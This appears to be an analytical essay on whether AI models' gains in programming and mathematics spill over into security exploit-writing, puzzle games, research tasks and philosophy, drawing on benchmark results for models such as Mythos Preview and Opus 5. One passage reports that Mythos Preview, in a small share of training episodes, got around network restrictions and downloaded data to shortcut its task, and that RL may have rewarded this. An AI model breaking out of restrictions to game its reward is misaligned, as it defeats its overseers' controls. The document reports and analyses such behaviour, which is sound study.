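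A large increase in successful attacks can come from a much smaller improvement in each step. Suppose an exploit needs 20 steps in a row, and the model succeeds at each with the same probability. At 80% per step, it completes about 1% of its attempts, and at 97% it completes about 54%. The size of the jump from two exploits to 181 alone doesn't show whether Anthropic trained for security, because a modest general improvement could have the same effect.

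Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI found it harder to judge how much the model had improved at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. On curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

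### Spillover or security training?

The rival explanation, which is speculation by outsiders, is that Anthropic used RL to train Mythos Preview directly on security tasks. They argue that security suits RL with a program as the judge, because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and open-source software offers almost unlimited practice material. Carlini and colleagues themselves describe one large class of flaws as particularly easy to verify: when they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, all proved real. Anthropic also had security tests for safety evaluations, which it could have converted into training tasks.

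The other argument for targeted training is that the gains were uneven. Supporters see a huge improvement in security, a substantial one in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. They think a larger base model would have improved everything modestly, and that a spike in one skill usually means a developer trained for it. The training might mainly have drawn out ability the model already had, but it would still have been aimed at security.

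The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| | If the skill spilled over | If Anthropic trained for it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring skills | Programming and reasoning improve strongly too | Security improves far more than its neighbours |
| Later models without security training | Security keeps improving with general ability | Security falls behind models that had the training |
| Rival laboratories | Equal programmers are about equally good at security | Rivals catch up quickly once they build similar training tasks |
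| Open-weight models | They catch up in security when they catch up in programming | They could catch up sooner with the right training tasks, perhaps within a year |

The leaps may also have come from both spillover and targeted training. RL on security tasks can only reward a model once it succeeds at some of them, and strong programming skills may make those first successes possible.

### Models without security training

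Two models that Anthropic released later, Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5 (July 2026), come close to a test. Anthropic intentionally avoided training either one on security tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better at security than Mythos Preview. The last column below gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

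| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench (flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine): complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| OSS-Fuzz (open-source programs): targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks): success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

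Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says neither model had training aimed at security. If that is accurate, this is the best evidence for spillover in a frontier model.

Opus 5's results also weaken the argument from uneven gains. On Toolathlon, a test of using office and web software, Opus 5 scored 80.6%, compared with 79.9% for Opus 4.8. On OfficeQA, which asks about old US Treasury documents, Opus 5 scored 78.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 77.6%. Opus 5's security scores rose far more, as Mythos Preview's had, so security scores can spike without security training. One reason is that the same gain in ability raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others, as the slopes in the Epoch Capabilities Index show.

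However, Opus 5 wrote far fewer exploits than Mythos 5, even though the two were comparable at AI research and Opus 5 was slightly ahead on most of the biology and chemistry tests, according to Anthropic. If general ability fully determined security skill, their exploit results should have been closer. Security training for Mythos 5 would explain the difference, but so might model size. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the publicly available counterpart of Mythos 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller.

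AISI found almost no gap when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts. On a newer network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These networks have common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so success probably depends more on planning and persistence than on skill at writing exploits. But Opus 5 failed to complete a simulated industrial network that Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts.

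General improvement seems to account for nearly all of the gain in finding flaws and much of the gain in running long attacks, but only part of the gain in writing exploits. Even these estimates may overstate the spillover, for two reasons. First, ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's security skills during training. If Opus 4.8 inherited some of that reduction, its 22 exploits are an artificially low starting point. Second, Opus 5 learned partly from text generated by other models. If a Mythos model wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have picked up useful habits from it without training on any security tasks.

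### Rival laboratories and open models

OpenAI has also attributed security gains to general progress. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports three consecutive large jumps on a test of professional-level hacking challenges, one with each new coding model, and says that broader improvements "translate to capability jumps" in specialised fields such as security. But it also lists much stronger security among the ways OpenAI had optimised the newest model, so it doesn't separate the effects of general progress from those of targeted optimisation.

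According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had trained the next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later. Since a competitor was already doing such training, it is more plausible that Anthropic also trained its model directly. But GPT-5.3-Codex also suggests that such training isn't enough for a leap as large as that of Mythos Preview, unless training a model to find flaws does little for its ability to exploit them.

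The later GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that it was about three months ahead of the trend in security, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 5 months that overlaps with Mythos Preview's. Some of the tests that made the two look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to show a difference between them. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six. The earlier version had finished it in three, so Anthropic may have improved the model's security skills late in training, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

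The same AISI study estimated models' time horizons on security tasks at 80% reliability. Before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's data implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Security and programming had therefore advanced at nearly the same pace, as one would expect if security skill were mostly a by-product of programming. They could also have advanced together because laboratories invest in both. Both new models then exceeded the security trend, but AISI couldn't measure by how much because Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks.

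The evidence on open-weight models is mainly about finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic presented as discoveries by Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, and writing an exploit, where the leap was clearest, is a different task from both. The prediction that open models could match Mythos Preview within a year, given the right training, can't be proved wrong before April 2027. If they do match it, the result will support the direct-training explanation only if their general programming ability is still well behind Mythos Preview's.

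### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Outsiders can't settle the question because they don't know which tasks the models were trained on. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on Opus 5, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's description covers only broad categories of data, such as public web pages, private datasets and text from other models. Nobody outside the company can count how many of the reinforcement learning (RL) tasks, each of which needs a problem, a working environment and a scoring program, concerned security.

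Anthropic's wording also differs between models. Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" security tasks for Opus 5, which implies that someone checked the training material for them. Its statement that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these skills is weaker, because it could be true even if a large share of the training was closely related to security.

Software repair is the obvious example. A model that practises fixing bugs has to find the faulty code, work out what triggers the fault and run the program to confirm it. A security researcher does all of this before writing an exploit. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help the model fix vulnerabilities also help it exploit them. If so, the transfer is real, but it is between closely related skills, like algebra and geometry. It is weak evidence on whether learning to program also improves a model's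 legal advice or philosophy.

Mythos Preview may also have practised breaking through security without Anthropic intending it. Anthropic disclosed that in about 0.01% of training episodes the model got around network restrictions, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut in its task. If the training included 100 million episodes, a rough outside guess, this would have happened about 10,000 times. Such episodes can earn a high reward, so RL would have encouraged the behaviour even though nobody had set a security task. That might have made the model more willing to break restrictions without making it more skilful, especially if it used the same few tricks each time.

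Anthropic could provide much better evidence by letting an independent evaluator inspect the list of training tasks. The evaluator would only need to publish the percentage of tasks that rewarded finding flaws, exploiting them or escaping restrictions.

### Games without instructions

In security, people dispute what Anthropic trained for. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to avoid such disputes by testing models on unfamiliar turn-based games, whose rules and goals they have to discover for themselves. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people, and the official results use games that the organisers don't publish.

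When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. By July, the verified scores in Anthropic's system card were 1.52% for Opus 4.8, 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Opus 5. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long game. The extra 37 points came from the harness, so part of an apparent leap in ability on such tests may be due to better context management.

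Nonetheless, one game offers a hint of spillover from mathematics. The foundation shared an AI judge's analysis of how Opus 5 had played it. The game involved mirror reflections, and by the second level Opus 5 had written down an equation for them. By the eighth, it had extended the equation to two dimensions and calculated where every piece should go before moving any. It cleared all eight levels in 294 actions. Opus 5 seems to have used mathematical skill in a task that wasn't presented as mathematics. That would also explain how a score based on efficiency can rise so suddenly, because a model that can calculate its moves wastes few of them. However, this evidence comes from one successful game, as interpreted by an AI model.

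Keeping the test's games secret prevents a developer from training on them, but not on similar games. Simple puzzle games are suitable for RL because programs can generate them in large numbers and check whether the player has won. Astra's score came six months after the test's release, which was enough time to build such games. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, which describes its score but not how OpenAI prepared the model. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is generally intelligent.

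Targeted practice on similar games would still have required some transfer, since each official game has its own rules. It is unclear how far the transfer went. Transfer from mathematics or programming to an unfamiliar game is considerably further than near transfer from one puzzle game to another.

### Research-level mathematics

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even higher. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the problems when the benchmark launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI released the corrected set after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The scoring program may also have rejected some correct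 answers in the early tests.

Little spillover from other fields is needed to explain this leap. Developers openly train on mathematics, and FrontierMath uses problems with definite answers so that a program can mark them. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI withholds others, and said in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the ones it could see. Even if OpenAI has kept to the agreement, it can train on similar hard problems.

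Tier 4's relatively weak link to the general capability factor in Burnham's analysis supports the same conclusion. The leap does demonstrate generalisation within mathematics, because the model solved problems that had been too hard for every earlier system. But a developer who trains on mathematics wants that result, so it doesn't count as spillover.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures its models' 80% time horizon on real research tasks. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interprets the results as flat from January to July 2026, while benchmark scores rose.

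If gains in mathematics and programming spread easily, AI research should be among the first fields to benefit, since it consists largely of programming, mathematics and analyzing experiments. Flat performance there suggests that models can improve greatly on well-defined problems without becoming more reliable at less defined work. Real research tasks come with vague instructions and results that are often slow to check, so they resemble the open-ended tasks that RL with checkable answers improves least.

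But an 80% horizon can also hide progress. Suppose a model fails 15% of tasks regardless of their length, because the request was unclear or the model lacked access to a file. To reach 80% overall, it then has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks. Its success rate on day-long tasks could rise from 50% to 75%, and the 80% horizon would barely change. Researchers may also give a better model harder work, which would make the series understate the improvement.

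The OpenAI series also wouldn't reflect several of the largest leaps in those months, because they came from Anthropic's models. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was only 7.78% by late July, and the company's big jump came with Astra in September. If the horizon stayed flat even with Astra, that would be much stronger evidence that skill at games and mathematics doesn't carry over to research.

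## Are language models getting better at philosophy?

Philosophy is a hard test of spillover because most of its questions are open-ended. Even so, language models have become much better at judging philosophical arguments since 2024, and the best ones correctly answer nearly every technical question about decision theory. Nobody has yet shown that a model can produce new philosophical ideas that experts want to keep. The rising scores come from commercial models, so they don't show what caused the improvement.

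### The parts of philosophical skill

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes one method philosophers use. They propose an analysis of a concept, such as "knowledge is justified true belief", and test it on unusual cases. When the analysis gives a strange result, they revise it or decide that their intuition was wrong. Carlsmith adds that this method draws on skills from other fields, including mathematics, legal analysis, forecasting and the arts. A model could be strong in some of these skills and weak in others.

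| Skill | Example | State of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the literature | Explaining what a Kantian would think of a white lie | Tests exist for ethics and law |
| Analysing an argument | Finding the premise that does the real work | Compared with expert ratings |
| Finding objections | Writing a counterexample to a definition | A scoring method exists, but no published trend |
| Rejecting a confused question | Refusing to explain why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't) | No established test |
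| Keeping track of uncertainty | Never being surer of "A and B" than of A | Consistency measured, accuracy mostly not |
| Producing new ideas | A proof or distinction that other philosophers adopt | Informal trials only |

A model can also know a theory without being able to use it. For example, it might define legal positivism correctly but fail to notice when a judge relies on it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) introduces separate tasks for knowing a theory and using it. Three annotators trained in law answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy behind each of 220 US court opinions, which gives 9,240 labels to compare with a model's answers.

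### A philosophical question with a right answer

Newcomb's problem shows how part of philosophy can be scored. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

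| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can bring about. The money is already in place, and taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more in either column, so you should take both. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor expected. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are

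opaque box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

so you should take only the opaque box.

Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. In a 2020 survey, the most popular answer to Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers was to take both boxes, chosen by about 39%, according to the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. But philosophers can agree on what each theory recommends. Suppose the opaque box might hold $1,001 instead of $1 million. Taking it alone is worth 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010. Evidential decision theory then recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, and a model that says it recommends anything else is wrong.

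DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 407 questions with right answers about situations in which an agent's choice gives evidence about what similar agents will do. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count towards the score. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 98%.

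The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote most of these questions, published an earlier study of Newcomb-like problems with colleagues in 2024. According to the LessWrong post's summary, models that did better on the technical questions were more likely to favour one box, as were models with higher general scores. All seven models tested for the post in early 2026 took one box.

When the author changed the million to $1,001, only DeepSeek's and Kimi's models switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated payoffs of about $990 and $1,010 and still chose the option with the smaller payoff. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend two boxes on those numbers, so this looks more like a failure to follow an argument to its conclusion, though the author considers it more principled than switching. The trial was informal. The author gave each model a few prompts and ran some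 of the chats in their own accounts.

The DTBench result is strong evidence that models can apply decision theory, but the questions are close to mathematics. They have definite answers, and many only require keeping careful track of who knows what. Transfer from mathematics to DTBench would therefore be fairly near transfer.

### Judging arguments

Most philosophical questions have no agreed answer to grade a model against. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, therefore score how well a model judges arguments, since people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an objection. For instance, an objection to utilitarianism based on infinite populations is nearly irrelevant if the position it attacks was only meant to cover finite ones. Their dataset, LMCA, pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques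 of them. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as how central the point it attacks is and how strongly it attacks that point, and give it an overall rating.

One text presents this argument as deriving an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is wrong because the premise only reports what someone believes. A better critique is of the second premise, because "all of her beliefs are true" means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

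Two of the three experts gave the bad critique an overall rating of 0, and the third gave it 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses LMCA to test models after fine-tuning, sets out a scoring rule that combines the errors on the different scales. Half the weight goes to the overall rating, a fifth to centrality multiplied by strength, a tenth each to correctness and clarity, and the rest to two minor scales. Measured against the main expert's ratings, Opus 4's error on this item is

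0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73

where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. This was one of its largest mistakes. Its average error across the dataset was about 0.24.

Cooper and colleagues ranked models by how well they ordered pairs of critiques of the same text, using the expert's ratings as the standard. If the expert rated two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, a model lost 0.7 points for putting them in the wrong order and nothing for putting them in the right order. The table gives the average loss for some of the models they tested in 2025, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02.

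| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.080 |

GPT-4o's loss was about 16% lower than a random guesser's, and GPT-5's was about 54% lower. The ranking mostly followed general capability, with newer and larger models doing better. Some of this skill may be superficial, because a model could do well by recognising a critique's style. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. One researcher, Emery Cooper, also rated nearly every critique, so a high score largely means agreeing with her. But experts who rated the same critiques agreed with one another more than models agreed with them.

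Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning reduced the loss in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average change was only about 0.001. Their best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training doesn't generalise to philosophical questions.

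The data don't fully support that guess. In several pairs, the same model had its reasoning switched on or off, so both versions had the same training. If practice in mathematics had made the model a better judge of arguments, both versions could have benefited. The comparison mainly shows that thinking for longer didn't help.

### The trend since 2024

LMCA has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which Redwood Research built in collaboration with Anthropic. DTBench makes up another 20%, and the last 20% is ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, if one copy of a model gives the probability of A and another copy gives the probability of "A and B", the second number should never be higher. The researchers generated nearly 14,000 such checks automatically, but count only the 567 they approved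 by hand.

Inconsistent answers show that something is wrong, but a model can be consistent without being right or suitably unsure. For example, a model that answered 50% to both questions above would pass the consistency test.

LMCA's score is now the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Epoch AI gives the estimated ceiling as 85, because experts themselves don't agree perfectly. The ceiling for the index is therefore

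0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. The ranking of the best models doesn't fully match their general capability. Claude Fable 5 is ahead of Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks, but it scores lower than Opus 5 on LMCA.

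The index tests whether a model can recognise a good objection, which is usually easier than thinking of one. LMCA can also measure how well a model thinks of objections. The model writes a new critique of a text, and a second model rates it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing critiques. Cooper and colleagues say these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to include them in the index later.

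### Moral dilemmas

One result in ethics is more pessimistic. *MoReBench* (2025) reports that neither model size nor scores in mathematics, programming and science predict how well models reason about moral dilemmas. For the benchmark, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. An AI judge decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets.

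The lack of correlation may come partly from the scoring. The main results grade the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but companies such as OpenAI usually release only a summary of that reasoning, which may leave out points the model considered. The criteria are also hard to meet. When experts wrote about 500 words of what they intended as high-quality reasoning, it averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

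Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates models because it gives them a different task from the philosophers, who wrote criteria. They asked models to write criteria too, and checked how much of the philosophers' criteria the models' criteria covered.

| Models | Experts' criteria covered by the model's own criteria | Score for open-ended answers |
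|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify nearly all the considerations that matter. But this test hardly separates Claude Opus 4.6 from a Llama model with three billion parameters, so either listing moral considerations is easy or the AI judge is too lenient. The open-ended answers separate the groups by about 15 points on average. At this coarse level, moral reasoning seems to improve with general capability, mostly in how well models put an analysis together.

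They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The change affects how good models look in absolute terms but doesn't explain why one model beats another.

Models' moral judgements may also be less stable than these scores suggest. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details could shift these judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

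### What experts make of model-written work

Early studies tested whether experts could tell a model's philosophical writing from a philosopher's. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review, describes comparisons of texts by GPT-3, a 2020 model, with texts by professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Trained experts told them apart more often than chance, but less reliably than expected. This test measures imitation more than philosophical skill, since a model can sound like Dennett without having a good argument.

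Blind grading is more informative, and the clearest recent example is from law. In the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions on contracts and rated answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues'. Like philosophy, law often requires judgement where there is no single right answer. But the answers were short explanations for students, which depend more on knowledge and clarity than on originality.

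Other assessments of models' philosophical ability are informal. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates and somewhere below those of doctoral students and professionals. This rating is a personal impression, not the result of set questions or blind grading. A contributor to *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, implies that AI plays a major role in producing important results in mathematics but not yet in philosophy.

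Michael Dickens, who has written a proof in population ethics, tried to get Claude to produce new impossibility proofs. These show that several plausible principles can't all be true, so one has to give up a principle or accept an unwelcome conclusion. The mathematics is often easier than in undergraduate mathematics courses. The hard part is choosing principles whose conflict is informative, so the task needs philosophical judgement as well as mathematical skill, which models have.

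Claude produced one proof in each of three sessions:

| What Claude set out to prove | Dickens's verdict |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain about morality doesn't let us escape a known impossibility result in population ethics | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
| A theory that values both total welfare and relief of the worst complaints is either inconsistent in its rankings or reducible to a single scale | Uninteresting, because the definition of "complaint" does all the work |
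| An aligned AI can't satisfy five reasonable principles at once | Uninteresting, because it is a trivial case of a theorem that Amartya Sen proved in 1970 |

Dickens gave the proofs only a quick check for correctness. A reader later noticed that the first one introduced a principle and never used it. Claude recognised the main weaknesses of the second and third proofs without being asked, so it was better at judging its work than at finding something worth proving. Dickens thinks generating dozens of proofs and filtering them might work better, and three attempts with one family of models can't rule that out.

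A larger test, the *AI Philosophy Competition*, is under way. It is open to essays written mainly by AI until 31 October 2026, and the judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entrants can guide the model and must explain how they produced each essay. The winning essays will show what people can get from models with effort, which may be much better than what a model produces when simply asked for an essay.

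### Would an earlier checkpoint do better?

Training on checkable tasks might even make models worse at philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests that an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, could beat the finished model at open-ended thinking. Heavy RLVR can narrow a model's ideas and encourage confident guesses, as discussed earlier. The essay suggests it may also make writing worse in ways that are hard to notice, with compressed sentences and jargon that seem precise but aren't.

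Confident guessing would be especially harmful in philosophy, where the best reply is often that the question rests on a mistake. The essay proposes testing for this with questions that have false premises, such as the Gödel question in the first table, and with contested questions posed as if they were settled, such as "Which moral theory is correct?" If RLVR harms models' ability to recognize flawed questions, they should challenge such questions less often as training continues.

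The essay also gives reasons why the finished model might do better. Research requires holding a long argument together and checking each step, and RLVR trains both. The training may also suppress unusual ideas without deleting them, in which case a user could recover some by asking for many answers.

The proposed comparison would give the same tasks to snapshots of one model taken before and after each major kind of training. Outsiders could start with open-weight model families that come in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Philosophers would give more weight to the reasoning than to the verdict, checking whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. They would also grade each snapshot's best attempt out of many.

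Which model looks better could depend on how many attempts each one gets. Suppose an early checkpoint finds an original and sound objection in 5% of its attempts, and the finished model does so in 0.5% but otherwise writes competent, familiar ones. With one attempt each, graders would probably prefer the finished model. With 50 attempts, the early checkpoint has a 92% chance of finding at least one original, sound objection, compared with 22% for the finished model, though someone would still have to pick it out from the rest.

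According to the essay, no one was known to have run this comparison. Even a well-run version would be hard to interpret, because developers mix the stages of training together. A checkpoint from before any RL has probably learned from reasoning written by earlier RLVR-trained models.

The nearest evidence comes from four of the ten pairs that Cooper and colleagues compared, in which the reasoning version was a separate model. The reasoning version had a slightly lower loss in the two Mistral pairs and the larger Qwen pair, and a slightly higher loss in the smaller Qwen pair. No difference exceeded 0.015, so these pairs show no sign that reasoning training badly damages the ability to judge arguments. But these models weren't snapshots from a single training run, and the hypothesis predicts the most harm to coming up with new ideas, which judging a critique doesn't require.

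### Where the improvement came from

At least two explanations other than spillover could account for the rise in philosophy scores.

One possible explanation is a common cause, better pretraining, that improves models in every domain. Newer models usually have better pretraining, and the LMCA ranking follows general capability about as one would expect if this were true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no extended reasoning mode, did about as well in 2024 as GPT-5 mini did a year later, so a model didn't need the newer style of training to judge arguments fairly well.

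The other is direct training, such as the work with philosophers described earlier. Decision-theory questions like DTBench's have definite answers, so a developer could use similar ones for RLVR. The CRI's creators also want developers to improve this skill. If developers work on it, later gains on the index will partly reflect that work, even if LMCA's own questions stay out of the training data.

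A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could keep philosophy out of the training and compare how well a mathematics-trained copy and a control copy of the same model judge arguments. The measuring tools already exist, and the experiment doesn't need a frontier model, since *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* ran LMCA on Google's small Gemma models.

Detecting a spillover of 0.01 would take about eight times as many pairs of critiques as the 2025 ranking used, or fewer if the two copies tend to make the same mistakes. With the ranking's 856 pairs, the uncertainty is about ±0.02 on each model's loss and roughly ±0.03 on the difference between two models. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was 0.066.

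## Does general ability bring philosophical skill with it?

Until someone runs such an experiment, predictions about AI's philosophical skill rest on indirect arguments. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent system to be good at philosophy, even if its developers don't aim for that. Others expect philosophy to fall behind every skill that developers can test.

### The argument from evolution

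The main argument for philosophical competence by default is an analogy with human evolution. In the Forethought essay mentioned earlier, Bentham’s Bulldog gives a version with roughly these premises:

1. Evolution did not select people for true philosophical beliefs. Getting Newcomb's problem right didn't help anyone have children.
2. Evolution selected a general capacity to reason, because reasoning helped people survive and reproduce.
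3. That capacity gave people philosophical knowledge.
4. Training AI systems to be highly capable in general will give them a similar capacity.

If all four are true, highly capable AI systems will have philosophical knowledge even if nobody trains them for it.

Bentham's Bulldog isn't sure whether gains in general ability will make AI systems good at philosophy. The essay gives about a 60% chance to a broader claim, that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. That claim covers any date and any method, including deliberate training, so the chance of this happening by default should be lower. Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI to surpass people because developers, unlike evolution, will aim for clear thinking about important subjects, but the skill would then come from direct training.

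Evolution is also more like building a better base model than training in a single domain, because it changed the brain itself over millions of years, in response to every problem our ancestors faced. The argument therefore supports a common cause of mathematical and philosophical ability, but it gives much less reason to think that practice at mathematics would make a model better at philosophy.

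### Do people have philosophical knowledge?

Premise 3 is hard to reconcile with how much philosophers disagree, since they have a general capacity to reason and have spent years applying it to philosophy. Whichever answer to Newcomb's problem is right, at least 61% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey didn't choose it. They were also divided about AI, with about 39% thinking that some future AI systems will be conscious.

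Bentham's Bulldog thinks people nonetheless know many philosophical truths, for example that the external world is real and that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, is false. A standard objection is that, in a world full of people in agony, adding more people in slightly less agony would count as an improvement because it raises the average. Philosophers with very different views can agree that this is a serious problem, and they seem much better at ruling theories out than at agreeing on one.

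The disagreement may also look worse than it is because of how philosophy is defined. Michael Dickens, who tested Claude on impossibility proofs, roughly defines it as the problems that remain after those we can study formally, with known methods, have become separate fields. Logic and physics were once part of philosophy, as was neuroscience more recently. If he is right, philosophy will always be full of disagreement, because a question stops counting as philosophy once people find a reliable way to answer it.

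This supports premise 3, because human reasoning has settled many questions that people once called philosophical. But it worsens the prospects for those that remain. Dickens argues that without a known method, developers don't know how to train a model on these questions or judge the result. He therefore expects powerful AI to be worse at philosophy than at skills developers can measure, though he makes an exception for formal proofs.

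The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is one more science, in which thousands of researchers gradually add to what is known. He also thinks theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. If so, skill at theoretical science should carry over to philosophy. But for training, feedback matters more than how we classify the subject. A system that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at engineering, but it could keep building bridges without ever discovering that its theory of personal identity was mistaken.

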